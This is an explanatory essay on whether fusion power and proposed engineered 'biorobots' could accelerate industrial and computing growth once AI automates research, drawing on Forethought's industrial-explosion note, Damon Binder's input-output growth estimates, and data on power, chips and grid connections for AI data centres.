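# Fusion power and macroscopic biotechnology as routes to rapid growth in computing and industry

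## What are the two proposals, and what would they speed up?

Some writers on the long-term future think that fusion power and macroscopic biotechnology could make industry and computing hardware grow far faster than they do today. Fusion power, which is still in development, is electricity generated by joining light atomic nuclei, the kind of reaction that heats the sun. Macroscopic biotechnology is only a proposal, made in 2025, to design large organisms that do industrial work and grow them from small ones that breed within days. Fusion would supply energy, and the organisms would dig, carry and build.

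Both proposals concern what happens once AI systems can do the mental work of scientists and engineers. Physical production might then be the slow part. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined how it could speed up in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, a group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. Once robots can do every job in a robot factory, including building the next factory, they can keep adding to their own numbers, and production accelerates. Hadshar and Davidson call this an industrial explosion and divide it into three stages. At first AI systems direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots then replace those workers, and eventually very small machines replace the robots, because small things are faster to build. Fusion would enlarge the energy supply at any of these stages. Macroscopic biotechnology would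 add another kind of worker.

### Doubling times

A quantity that grows at a steady percentage rate doubles at regular intervals, and the length of that interval is its doubling time. Ten doublings multiply the quantity by about a thousand, and twenty by about a million. A footnote to *Green goo is plausible*, an earlier forum post about fast-spreading engineered organisms, estimates the doubling time of corn. A quarter-gram seed produces a quarter-kilogram cob in about 80 days. That thousandfold gain takes ten doublings, or one every eight days. Counting the stalk, leaves and roots shortens the doubling time to about seven days.

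An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year doubles in 23 years. When doubling takes only days, the size of the starting stock hardly matters. Starting with a thousandth of the stock adds ten doublings, which take 20 days at two days each but 230 years at 23 years each. The biotechnology proposal relies heavily on this. However, a doubling time holds only while the conditions behind it last. A corn crop can't keep doubling every week, because it runs out of land, water and fertiliser.

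### Power, energy and compute

Power is the rate at which energy is produced or used. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, draws up to 700 watts of power. Running continuously at that level for a year, it uses about 6,100 kilowatt-hours of energy. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. A one-gigawatt plant running continuously for a year would produce about 8.8 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours.

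Compute is the capacity of computer hardware, here mostly AI chips in data centres, to carry out calculations. It requires electricity, buildings with cooling, wiring and network links, and chips, which come from a small number of very expensive fabrication plants. A shortage of any one of these limits compute, so more electricity doesn't help a company that cannot get chips. Better chip designs also add compute. Hadshar and Davidson estimate that the number of calculations a dollar's worth of AI chip can perform doubles about every two years.

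Data centres used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to one estimate, or 55 gigawatts on average. That was about 1.6 per cent of world electricity use, which is roughly 30,000 TWh a year, or 3.4 terawatts on average. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024. If both estimates cover the same things, data-centre use grew by 17 per cent in a year, a rate that would double it in four and a half years. World electricity use has lately grown by 3 or 4 per cent a year, which would double it in about twenty years. AI accounts for only part of data-centre use, and electricity for only part of all energy use, since most vehicles and many furnaces still burn fuel directly.

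### Fusion as a source of energy for growth

Most fusion plants now in development aim to burn deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. At temperatures above 100 million degrees, their nuclei collide hard enough to merge into helium, releasing a neutron and a large amount of energy. The plant captures that energy as heat and turns part of it into electricity. One gram of the fuel releases about 94,000 kilowatt-hours of heat. Before turbine losses, that is enough energy to run fifteen H100 chips for a year.

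The case for fusion starts from a weakness of solar power. A commenter on the forum copy of *The Industrial Explosion* argued that Hadshar and Davidson had been too optimistic about solar-powered factories that copy themselves. Before a solar panel can contribute to the next factory, it has to produce as much energy as it took to make. The time this takes is called the energy payback time, and the whole system cannot double faster than that. Another commenter replied that fusion would outperform solar and was reasonably likely to be viable if the world had abundant, extremely superhuman AI systems. The same person doubted that solar's payback time has to stay near a year, because duckweed, a floating plant that lives on sunlight, can double in a day or two.

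That reply included no estimate of how long a fusion plant would take to generate as much energy as went into making its steel, concrete and magnets, and the comparison with solar depends on that number. It was also subject to a large condition about AI. The remaining, modest claim is that a civilisation with working fusion plants could add energy day and night without covering more land in solar panels. It would still need people or machines to build the plants.

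### Biorobots as a source of labour

In several 2025 threads on LessWrong, an online forum where researchers and amateurs argue about AI and its risks, one commenter proposed a route to fast growth that starts with macroscopic biotechnology rather than conventional robots or molecular machines. One version appears in the comments on *The Industrial Explosion*, in which Hadshar and Davidson cited fruit flies as a benchmark. A fruit fly population can double in days in good conditions, so they suggested that a self-copying machine with a simple brain might do the same. The commenter wanted to breed artificial creatures of about the flies' size and speed.

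AI systems would first design the DNA, and a laboratory would make a few fly-sized animals that carry it. These would breed on cheap feed, doubling in number every one to three days. Their DNA would also encode a much larger animal, in which each of their cells could take on a specialised role. Once there were enough flies, they would gather and merge into one large working body through a process like metamorphosis, in which a caterpillar's tissues break down and re-form as a butterfly. The proposer called such a body a biorobot, meaning an engineered, animal-like organism that does physical work under the direction of AI or people. In the proposer's example, each biorobot weighs 100 kilograms, and breeding enough mass for ten billion of them takes about 100 days.

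AI systems running on ordinary chips would steer the biorobots remotely, so the biorobots would not have to understand their work. Only the finished bodies would need steering, since the flies could live by instinct. The biorobots would then build conventional mines, factories and power stations, along with their supply chains, and these would be used to make chips, fusion plants and metal robots. The proposer doubted that organisms could produce efficient chips or fusion plants themselves. Organisms would do the manual work and perhaps form the cruder parts of factories and chemical works. The proposer said that getting from that stage to chips and fusion might take up most of the time.

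Another participant objected that biomass is not scarce. Rice farming alone leaves about a billion tonnes of straw in the fields each year, and a large company could afford to buy it. The proposer answered that the flies multiply something much rarer than biomass, namely cells with the designed DNA, which laboratories can make only in small amounts. That answers the point about straw. The objector's second argument, that the breeding is easy compared with getting a single biorobot to work at all, is harder to answer.

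Davidson agreed that the last of the three stages should include small-scale biotechnology as well as nanotechnology. He was less sure about flies, because as far as he could tell, metamorphosis reshapes a single animal as it grows. He asked whether anything in nature resembles millions of small animals combining into a large one. He also pointed out that bigger and more sophisticated organisms clearly tend to take longer to reproduce.

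Both technologies would increase compute only indirectly. Fusion would increase the supply of energy, and therefore of materials that take a lot of electricity to make, such as aluminium. Biorobots would increase the supply of physical labour, and therefore the output of mines and building sites. Compute would grow only if the extra energy and labour went into chip plants and data centres that could use them.

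The proposer combined the two ideas because living bodies also need energy. The appendix to *The Industrial Explosion* puts a human body's power consumption at 100 watts. At that rate, ten billion biorobots would use a terawatt, close to a third of the world's average electricity supply, and after two more doublings they would use more than all of it. The proposer suggested that with fusion, the biorobots' total mass could grow well beyond that of billions of humans. But animals need food rather than electricity, so the scheme also needs a way to turn the fusion plants' electricity into food on an enormous scale.

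### Why animals

Writers who expect very fast growth have usually looked to molecular nanotechnology, machines that assemble products by controlling individual atoms and molecules. The engineer Eric Drexler described the idea at length in *Nanosystems* (1992). Many people doubt that such machines are possible. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* acknowledges this doubt, but argues that the range of possible designs is so large that something with similar practical effects is likely to exist. The proposer of macroscopic biotechnology wanted an example that did not depend on that argument. Animals already turn feed and air into muscle and more animals without a worldwide supply chain, so some of the arguments against nanotechnology cannot apply to them.

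Believers in nanotechnology can also point to a living model. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes algae as solar-powered factories a thousandth of a millimetre wide that copy themselves in less than a day. Their cells contain ribosomes, which assemble proteins according to genetic instructions, and proteins can help build structures out of other materials. Algae show that molecular machinery can copy itself, but they are weaker evidence for machines that would build almost anything to order. The biotechnology proposal has a similar gap, because the insects that breed fast are small, while large, strong animals breed slowly.

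The proposer's other motive came from a dispute over AI forecasts. Some forecasters expect a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software at an accelerating pace without needing more chips. Sceptics answer that progress will need many more chips, which can be made only as fast as human industry allows. The proposer argued that the sceptics could be right about software and still wrong about the speed of industry, if organisms multiplied the workforce that builds chip plants. The argument assumes AI that does research about a hundred times as fast as people, and the proposer expected biorobots a year or two after such AI. The proposer thought a software explosion was the more likely outcome and acknowledged that it would make biorobots much less important, because AI far beyond human ability would then appear on existing hardware.

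One critic objected that designing an animal to order would take a superhuman understanding of biology, and that an AI with that understanding would make the pace of industry irrelevant. The proposer replied that AI of roughly human ability might manage it with enough computing time and fast, accurate simulators of chemistry and biology. The critic expected such simulators to come after superhuman AI. Biorobots would therefore matter only if there is a period when AI can design a new kind of animal but is still held back by a shortage of chips. Neither had a way to tell whether that period would occur or how long it would last.

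The research institute Epoch AI complained in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* that people have thought a lot about how good AI might become and far less about how hard particular technologies will be to develop. Its suggested method starts by defining the technology concretely and then stating assumptions about AI. Fusion is easy to define concretely, since a power station either sends out more electricity than it takes in or doesn't. The biorobot's proposer specified its weight and breeding rate, and set the abilities of existing animals as a general standard. The design of the control link is still open. One participant suggested putting microwave antennae in the flies so that a central AI could direct each one, but an antenna only delivers a signal. Hadshar and Davidson observed of real fruit flies that a computer chip will run any program written in its own code, but there is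 no comparable code that a fly's brain could interpret.

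## How fast could industry grow without either technology?

Two recent estimates suggest that ordinary factories, run by AI and staffed by robots, could double physical output roughly once a year. Fusion and biorobots would have to beat that rate. Hadshar and Davidson based their estimate on the price of equipment and robots, while the physicist Damon Binder based his on US government records of what each industry buys from the others. Both estimates assume that machines can already do all the work.

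### Capital payback time

The capital payback time, T, is the number of years a stock of mines, smelters, machine tools, robots and power stations takes to produce its own replacement, counting every indirect input. If the owners reinvest all the output and put new equipment to work at once, the stock grows at a rate of 1/T a year and doubles in T × ln 2, or about 0.69T, years. A payback time of two years therefore gives a growth rate of 0.5 a year and a doubling time of about 17 months. The doubling time is shorter than the payback time because each new machine adds to output before the full replacement is finished.

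Consumption slows growth. If people reinvest only half of what the equipment makes, each doubling takes twice as long. In the discussion under the note, a co-author acknowledged that Forethought's analysis assumes full reinvestment, whereas people today consume about 80 per cent of output. At that rate, each doubling would take five times as long. Construction time also slows growth, because a half-built factory ties up steel and machinery without producing anything.

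### The first robot doublings

In the first of the three stages, AI systems direct human workers. Forethought's tenfold estimate for this stage is the product of three gains. Real-time instruction might double what each worker produces, because the best manual workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Better planning might triple the output of whole firms, since top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. The manual workforce might also double as people who lose desk jobs to AI join it. Together these gains multiply to twelve, which Hadshar and Davidson give as about ten.

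The doubled workforce is the weakest of these. One commenter pointed out that manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, so there are too few office workers to double the total. Another passed on the criticism that the estimate assumes workers' ability follows a bell curve. If a few workers are instead many times better than the rest, AI direction could achieve much more. Either way, the gain happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

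Growth can continue once robots replace the workers. Forethought's main estimate of the first robot doubling time compares the value factories add each year with the value of their buildings and machines. US manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which suggests a doubling in about two years (the note gives both figures in billions, evidently by mistake). The calculation leaves out wages, which are roughly half the cost of new equipment, but Hadshar and Davidson expect running factories around the clock to make up for that. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which would lengthen the estimate a little, while better management by AI could cut it by a factor of two to four. Hadshar and Davidson's final estimate is a year or less.

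Dividing capital by annual output gives a payback time rather than a doubling time. With continuous reinvestment, the same figures give a doubling time of 17 months before any of the adjustments, so the estimate is slightly conservative on this point.

They also estimated how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and twice as well would earn $240,000 a year, so it would recover a price of about $100,000 in five months. But that price includes only a small part of the factory's cost, because the maker spreads the cost over perhaps ten years of production. An industry that doubles every year has to recover the cost in one year, which makes the factory's share of the price ten times as large. Factories also take one to two years to build, and rushing them is expensive. These corrections lengthen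 the estimate to between one and two years. Removing the pay of human engineers and managers shortens it to about one year.

Hadshar and Davidson gave this second method less weight. They also report its result inconsistently, as about a year in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix. The world's stock of industrial robots most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years. Those products could grow quickly because the rest of the economy, which was growing slowly, supplied their materials and machinery. In an industrial explosion, the suppliers would have to double every year as well.

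### How the doublings would speed up

Costs usually fall as an industry gains experience. In most of the sectors Forethought lists, production has to double between one and ten times before the cost halves. For the economy as a whole, it has to double three times. If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. Hadshar and Davidson expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot stock.

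The table takes the middle case, in which the first doublings last a year each and the growth rate doubles after every third one.

| Doublings | Time for each | Years since the start | Size of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 12 months | 3.0 | 8 times |
| 4 to 6 | 6 months | 4.5 | 64 times |
| 7 to 9 | 3 months | 5.3 | 512 times |
| 10 to 12 | 46 days | 5.6 | 4,096 times |
| 13 to 15 | 23 days | 5.8 | 32,768 times |
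| 16 to 18 | 11 days | 5.9 | 262,144 times |

The periods last 3 years, 1.5 years, 0.75 years and so on, so their total approaches six years. Taken literally, the model implies an infinite stock of robots after six years, so some part of it must fail before then. If costs fall a little with every doubling rather than in steps, the stock becomes infinite after just under five years.

Hadshar and Davidson used animals to estimate how fast the doublings could become. Besides fruit flies, they considered rats, which can double in about six weeks, and they suggested days or weeks as an upper bound on how fast robots could double. A commenter objected that evolution need not have found the fastest possible replicator. In Forethought's discussion, one of the two agreed that "upper bound" was the wrong label, but added that the true limit could also be slower, because a fly may be unable to rebuild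 an economy.

Forethought calculated whether robots could reach such speeds before they filled the Earth, starting from the 100,000 humanoid robots made so far and allowing for 100 trillion, a billionfold increase. The doubling time falls to a few hours on the middle assumption about learning. The most aggressive assumption brings it below a second, which no factory could achieve.

The result depends heavily on the starting point. Humanoid robotics is a tiny industry with almost all of its learning still to come, but the mines, smelters and power stations that support it are large and old. The same note estimates that world energy use has room to grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If costs fall with the size of the whole industrial base, that much growth would shorten a one-year doubling time to between 17 and 37 days, which is easier to defend than a doubling time of hours. Hadshar and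 Davidson acknowledge that some other kind of equipment might improve more slowly than robots and limit overall growth.

### Binder's input-output estimate

Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, used a different method in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) and found a similar initial growth rate. He used input-output tables, in which a government records what every industry buys from every other. The column for aluminium smelting, for instance, might show how much electricity, ore and machining the industry buys for each dollar of metal it produces. Other tables list the buildings and machines that each industry owns and how quickly they wear out. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to use such data to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if it reinvested everything.

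*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the first post in Binder's series, sets out the method for calculating the maximum growth rate. Each industry's product is used as an input to other production, as a replacement for worn-out equipment, or as new equipment. This gives the equation x = Ax + Dx + gKx, where x lists the outputs of all the industries, g is the growth rate, and the tables A, D and K hold the inputs, replacements and equipment needed per dollar of output. Only one value of g lets every industry have a positive output, and that value is the maximum growth rate. The solution also gives the mix of industries that achieves it, which has far more machinery and metal production than today's economy and far fewer consumer services.

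Binder took 398 industries from the US tables for 2017 and replaced their workers with robots and data centres. His central case assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and uses an outside estimate of the human brain's computing power, which implies that one eight-chip server could do the work of more than a hundred people. He doubled the equipment needed for mining, to allow for poorer ores and a switch away from fossil fuels. He also added average delays of one month for machinery and six months for buildings. He assumed no new technology beyond what is needed to automate the work.

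If plants ran as hard as they could in a national emergency, the economy would grow at a rate of 0.59 a year and double in 1.2 years. If every plant ran all 168 hours of the week, it would double in nine months. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the two. When he assumed that people consume part of the output, the doubling times rose to 2.2 and 1.2 years. He repeated a simpler version of the calculation for 18 industrial countries and found similar rates, so the result isn't specific to the United States.

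The cost of robots and computers has surprisingly little effect on the growth rate. Even if labour were free, factories would still need buildings, machine tools and power lines, and industry can grow only as fast as it can make them. With robots and computing at ten times the central cost estimate, the economy still doubles in just over two years at today's rate of plant use. Biorobots mainly offer labour, so if metal robots are already cheap, even cheaper biorobots would barely raise the growth rate. To raise it much, they would have to arrive sooner than metal robots, or replace machines and buildings as well as workers.

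The estimate for brain-like computing is much less certain than the robot's price. Its plausible range spans four orders of magnitude, so testing a tenfold higher cost does not cover the most expensive cases. Binder conceded in the comments that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth substantially, though he expected them to fall quickly.

All these rates describe an economy that has already rebuilt itself for growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* covers the transition, in which the old economy invests a share of its income in a small automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles after (1/g) × ln(1 + gv/s) years, where g is the automated sector's yearly growth rate, s is the share of income invested and v is the capital needed for each dollar of yearly output. With g at 0.6, v at 2 and s at a tenth, the first doubling takes 4.3 years.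 Raising s to a fifth shortens that by only about a year. In his fuller model of the transition, Binder found that electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

### The slowest sectors and the switch to solar

Each industry also has its own payback time. For steel, this is how long the steel industry would take to make all the steel in a second steel industry, including the steel in its suppliers' machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* compares these times for an economy on its present mix of fuels and for one that runs entirely on electricity from solar panels. The growth rates are higher throughout than in the first post because Binder used more favourable assumptions. For example, he removed equipment that only serves human workers.

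| | Present fuels | Solar electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electric power | 30 days | 19 months |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| Doubling time of the whole economy | 7 months | 17 months |

On present fuels, the whole economy grows much more slowly than any single industry could if its other inputs were free. Power stations need steel, steelworks need power, and both need machine tools, so all of them must expand together. Energy is the slowest-growing part in both columns. Its growth is far slower with solar panels because nearly all their cost comes at the start, whereas a gas plant is cheap to build and its fuel is bought later. On solar electricity, the power industry would take at least 13 months to double even if its other inputs were free, which is close to the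 17 months for the whole economy.

Binder then set the cost of all energy to zero. The maximum growth rate rose from 1.15 a year to about 1.5, which shortens the doubling time from seven months to five and a half. No energy source could do better than that in his model, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Fusion would therefore add little to an economy that kept burning fossil fuels. Free energy would help an economy powered by today's solar panels much more, roughly tripling its growth rate. But fusion could provide only part of that gain, because fusion plants are large and complicated equipment that must also be built.

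### How long a solar panel takes to repay its energy

The commenter who thought Hadshar and Davidson too optimistic about solar-powered factories was making the same point in terms of energy alone. The energy payback time limits growth just as the capital payback time does. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* puts it at about a year for today's silicon panels in large solar farms. The panels could therefore double no faster than every eight months, even if everything except energy were free. At one doubling a year, making more panels would take 69 per cent of their electricity, leaving less than a third for the rest of industry. Yearly doubling is just possible with this payback time, but slightly out of reach with the 19-month figure in the table, which includes more of the supply chain.

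The reply about duckweed shows that no physical law fixes the payback time at a year. But duckweed is weaker evidence about power stations, because it stores energy as plant matter and delivers no electricity. Binder similarly cautions that although some algae double every couple of hours, they can't hold a large structure together or send energy over a distance.

Binder's own proposal is a solar panel that resembles the plastic sheeting farmers lay over crops. Most of the material in today's panels is there to help them survive 25 years outdoors. If the number of panels doubles every few months, each needs to last only a year, so its layers can be extremely thin. Binder added batteries that store energy by turning iron oxide into iron, and 1,000 kilometres of power line. The whole system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. When he included the energy to build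 the factories, and the time to build them and process the materials, the shortest possible doubling time was 16 days. With factories as heavy as today's, it was about a month, not counting the time for construction and processing.

No one has built this system. It needs stacked layers of perovskites, light-absorbing crystals that no one yet uses at scale in that form. Tests have shown that one of the battery catalysts works for hundreds of hours, but not that it lasts a year. Binder calculated only how fast the energy supply could grow, and he thinks vehicles, robots and chips could be harder to multiply. Still, the design weakens the argument for fusion, because the same AI systems and robots that could make fusion plants cheap might make short-lived solar panels cheap first.

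### Closure

A payback time shows how fast a system can grow only if the system can make everything it needs. Closure is the share of its own parts and materials that a self-reproducing system can make. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, describes a factory that would copy itself on the Moon. Rockets would land about 100 tonnes of machinery, which would dig and refine lunar soil, make parts from it and build a second factory within a year. The study team thought the factory could reach a closure of 90 to 96 per cent. The rest would come from Earth, mostly light items that are hard to make, such as microchips and precision bearings.

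At 96 per cent closure, each new 100-tonne factory needs four tonnes from Earth. That is easy to supply for the first copy, but the tenth doubling adds 512 factories, which need about 2,000 tonnes in a single year, and the next doubling needs twice as much. If Earth could send only 400 tonnes a year, the Moon would gain at most 100 factories a year, and growth would be linear rather than exponential.

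Olivia Borgue and Andreas Hein's *Near-Term Self-Replicating Probes* (2021) describes a small spacecraft, based on existing or nearly existing technology, that would copy only about 70 per cent of its own mass and carry the microchips and other complex electronics from home. Every 100 tonnes of copies would need about 30 tonnes of supplies, compared with four tonnes for the lunar factory.

The world economy has complete closure, because it makes every machine it uses. Hadshar and Davidson rely on this in Forethought's note, where they expect that a large network of factories could together make all its own parts, not that a single robot could copy itself. Closure is harder for smaller networks, which is why a small lunar base has to import its chips. Biorobots appeal to their proposer because a single animal makes all of its own parts from food.

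Binder's model in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* assumes full closure. It leaves out trade, so the automated economy makes everything the United States now imports. Input-output tables also tend to hide small, essential products, because they average thousands of goods into each industry and measure them in dollars. When a commenter suggested that advanced chips might hold back growth, Binder was sceptical but agreed that a larger sector in his tables could hide such a bottleneck.

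### Scarce inputs

Factories can't make robots without ore and energy, and one critic of Hadshar and Davidson argued that the prices of both would soar. In a footnote to their Forethought paper, Hadshar and Davidson had already argued that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or mined better. Another commenter replied that for most of history, people lived at the limit of what their land could feed.

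Binder's figures are more useful than either appeal to history. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so its costs can rise a lot with little effect on the total. He estimates in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* that copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much mining equipment per tonne over the first several doublings, which would reduce a growth rate of 0.79 a year by only about 0.02. Iron and aluminium are abundant enough not to be a constraint.

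The estimate stops applying once resources become scarce enough. The copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2 per cent in 1900 to about 0.5 per cent today, and would fall to roughly 0.15 per cent in an economy ten times the present size. Below about 0.1 per cent, the copper is held inside the crystals of ordinary rock instead of forming separate grains, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, though the cables have to be thicker. Gold is harder to replace, and a commenter calculated that getting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the whole economy produces. Oil would run short first. Building the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves, after which industry would have to switch to electricity or make its fuel another way. Binder estimates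 that at today's production costs, an economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

These estimates suggest that a few doublings are feasible, but a little over three would already make the economy ten times larger, and the schedule in the first table has eighteen. Nobody has shown that ores would last through all eighteen, and the argument for the later doublings depends on AI systems inventing substitutes that don't yet exist.

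### Possible or likely?

Vasco Grilo recommended Binder's article, but wrote in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible and "say very little about its likelihood". This is fair, and Binder partly agrees. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, he writes that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly forecasting that full automation will not happen. He adds that they may be right, but that this is a forecast about technology rather than economics.

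Binder does give reasons to expect explosive growth after full automation. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, workers released from the other nineteen could move into it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. He thinks AI would probably have learned the remaining tasks by then. Slow adoption would delay this growth by a few years, which is small compared with the uncertainty over when such AI will arrive. A government could forbid robot factories, but its neighbours would then gain the profits and the military advantage. If output doubled every year, a neighbour with a two-year head start would produce four times as much.

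Demand is a less obvious obstacle. Under Binder's first post, a commenter asked who would be buying a new car every other day. Part of the answer is that most people are still poor. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which would provide demand for the first three or four doublings. For later doublings, another commenter suggested arms races and ideological projects, but the first replied that those are special circumstances and not how an economy ordinarily works. Binder's growth rates require someone to keep reinvesting most of the output after people have what they want, and input-output tables don't show whether anyone would.

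## Is energy what limits the growth of computing?

Many American data centres have to wait for power, which holds back some computing. But electricity is only about 7 per cent of the cost of an AI data centre, and a terawatt of new supply could run more chips than the world would make in fifty years at the 2025 rate.

### How many chips would a terawatt run?

Nvidia's B300, a recent AI chip, draws up to 1,400 watts, twice as much as an H100. The rest of the server, including its ordinary processors and storage, adds 53 per cent to the chip's power. Network switches and management computers add 14 per cent to the server's total, and cooling and electrical losses add 40 per cent to the combined total at peak load. Epoch AI estimated these shares, mostly from Nvidia's specifications for a slightly older system. Together they multiply the chip's power by 2.44, so each B300 needs about 3.4 kilowatts.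 A gigawatt would run about 290,000 of them, and a terawatt about 290 million.

Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers sold about 7.7 million AI chips in the first nine months of 2025. At that rate, about 10 million a year, making 290 million chips would take 28 years. But most of the chips sold were smaller than a B300, so power is a fairer comparison. A year's chips needed about 18 gigawatts, including overheads, so it would take 56 years to make enough chips to use a terawatt. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that most of the estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, but it would still take several decades.

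The computing capacity of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while the work they do per watt has improved by about 40 per cent a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The power they need therefore grows about 2.4-fold a year. The record for power at a single site has risen almost as fast, doubling every ten months since mid-2024.

Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would draw about 30 gigawatts if they ran at full load together. If current trends continued, AI would need a terawatt by early 2030. That is nearly a third of the world's present electricity supply, and supplying it in four years would be very hard. Paying for the data centres would be at least as hard. A comment under Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), a forum post about the growth of AI training, puts the cost of a gigawatt data centre at about $50 billion, including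 chips. At that price, a terawatt would cost $50 trillion, or about a year and a half of US economic output.

### What free electricity would save

Epoch AI estimates that a typical American data centre with a gigawatt of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year, with the price of the chips and buildings spread over their working lives. The equipment runs at 71 per cent of its rated power on average, and cooling and losses add 14 per cent to its energy use over a year. The data centre therefore uses about 7.1 TWh a year, which costs $590 million at the model's price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour.

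Electricity is about 7 per cent of the total yearly cost. If it were free, a company with a fixed budget could buy about 7.5 per cent more compute. Fusion power would not be free, so the gain would be smaller. Electricity's share depends heavily on how long the chips last. If owners replace them after three years, the yearly cost rises to about $13 billion and electricity falls to 4.5 per cent of it. If the chips last seven years, the yearly cost is about $7 billion and electricity is 8.4 per cent of it.

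A delay in getting power costs far more than the power itself. If the same data centre were finished but had no power for a year, its owner would still bear most of the other $7.9 billion in costs, which is about thirteen times the electricity bill. A company in that position would pay several times the usual price to get electricity sooner.

### Waiting for a connection

The United States has enough electricity for its data centres but struggles to deliver it where they need it, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. Before a grid operator connects a new power station or data centre, it simulates how the connection would change the flow of power and identifies which lines and substations need upgrading. The median wait to connect a power station rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months by 2023.

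Grid operators take connection requests in order of arrival, so developers file early, sometimes for the same project in several places. In October 2025, data centres with a combined demand of 143.5 gigawatts were waiting to join the main Texas grid, whose record demand was 85.9 gigawatts. The queued demand is nearly five times the power that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need, so much of it must be speculative. Developers eventually withdrew 72 per cent of the requests they had made since 2000.

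Companies that need power quickly generate their own. When xAI opened a data centre in Memphis in 2024, the grid could reportedly supply only 8 megawatts, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines there. But turbine makers can't expand without limit either. TBPN Digest (2026), summarising the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that a new turbine takes seven to ten years to develop, but that at least twelve manufacturers had won orders of more than 400 megawatts for American data centres, so buyers aren't limited to the best-known makers.

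Fusion would shorten few of these delays. A fusion plant that sold its electricity to the grid would join the same queue as a gas or solar plant and depend on the same power lines. A fusion plant next to a data centre could avoid the queue, but gas turbines already do that. Most fusion designs would also need turbines, transformers and local permits. Fusion would help more later, if gas or land for solar panels ran short.

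Changing the rules for connecting to the grid could help sooner. Texas lets new power stations connect before grid upgrades are finished if they agree to shut down when the lines are full, and its queue moves faster than any other in the country. Works in Progress also recommends auctioning places in the queue, so that serious projects can overtake speculative ones. Much of the existing system is idle outside the busiest hours. In Texas, for example, 42 per cent of capacity went unused half the time in 2024.

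### Chips, memory and money

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of fast memory, which manufacturers join on a common base in a step called advanced packaging. A shortage of processors, memory or packaging limits how many chips they can finish. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in a headline that memory made up nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components. The share could have risen because chips carry more memory or because memory costs more. Either way, building more processor plants alone would not raise the output of AI chips.

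A commenter under Nesov's post said that packaging and memory were already limiting the growth of computing in 2025. The commenter estimated that AI used only 5 to 10 per cent of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading processors. AI companies could therefore keep growing for a while by taking over capacity that now makes chips for phones and laptops. At the commenter's estimate of 65 per cent growth a year, they would fill all of those lines in about five or six years. Another commenter expected factory capacity to become a problem sooner, around 2028.

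After that, growth would require new factories. TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Data centres and power stations also take a long time to build, and Second and Ho (2025) argued in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that such lead times would slow the growth of compute.

In China, ample electricity has not made up for a shortage of AI chips. The technology analyst Rui Ma toured the country's AI centres in 2025 and reported that people there treated energy as a "solved problem", according to Fortune (2025). Yet Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, shipped the equivalent of only 132,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2025. Voronoi, which publishes data graphics, put Nvidia's shipments at 2.96 million, and Huawei's share of the five largest makers' total works out at about 3 per cent. The shortage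 is partly political, because American export controls have limited China's access to foreign chips.

Money is also becoming a constraint. America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on AI computing in 2026, or 2 per cent of US output, and worldwide spending on data centres will reach almost $1 trillion, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). At $50 billion a gigawatt, $1 trillion would buy about 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity.

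The leading AI companies can grow faster than the industry. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so they could grow to several times their size by taking a larger share. Once they had most of it, total production would limit their growth. Epoch AI judged that speeding up production from its present level "would require dramatic economic changes".

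### Power or chips?

The heads of the large AI companies tend to say that power limits the growth of computing. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has predicted that every future data centre will be "power-limited", and Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that the American AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028 and warned that the country's energy system was not equipped for such growth. These companies would benefit from faster permits and grid connections, so they have a reason to stress the problem.

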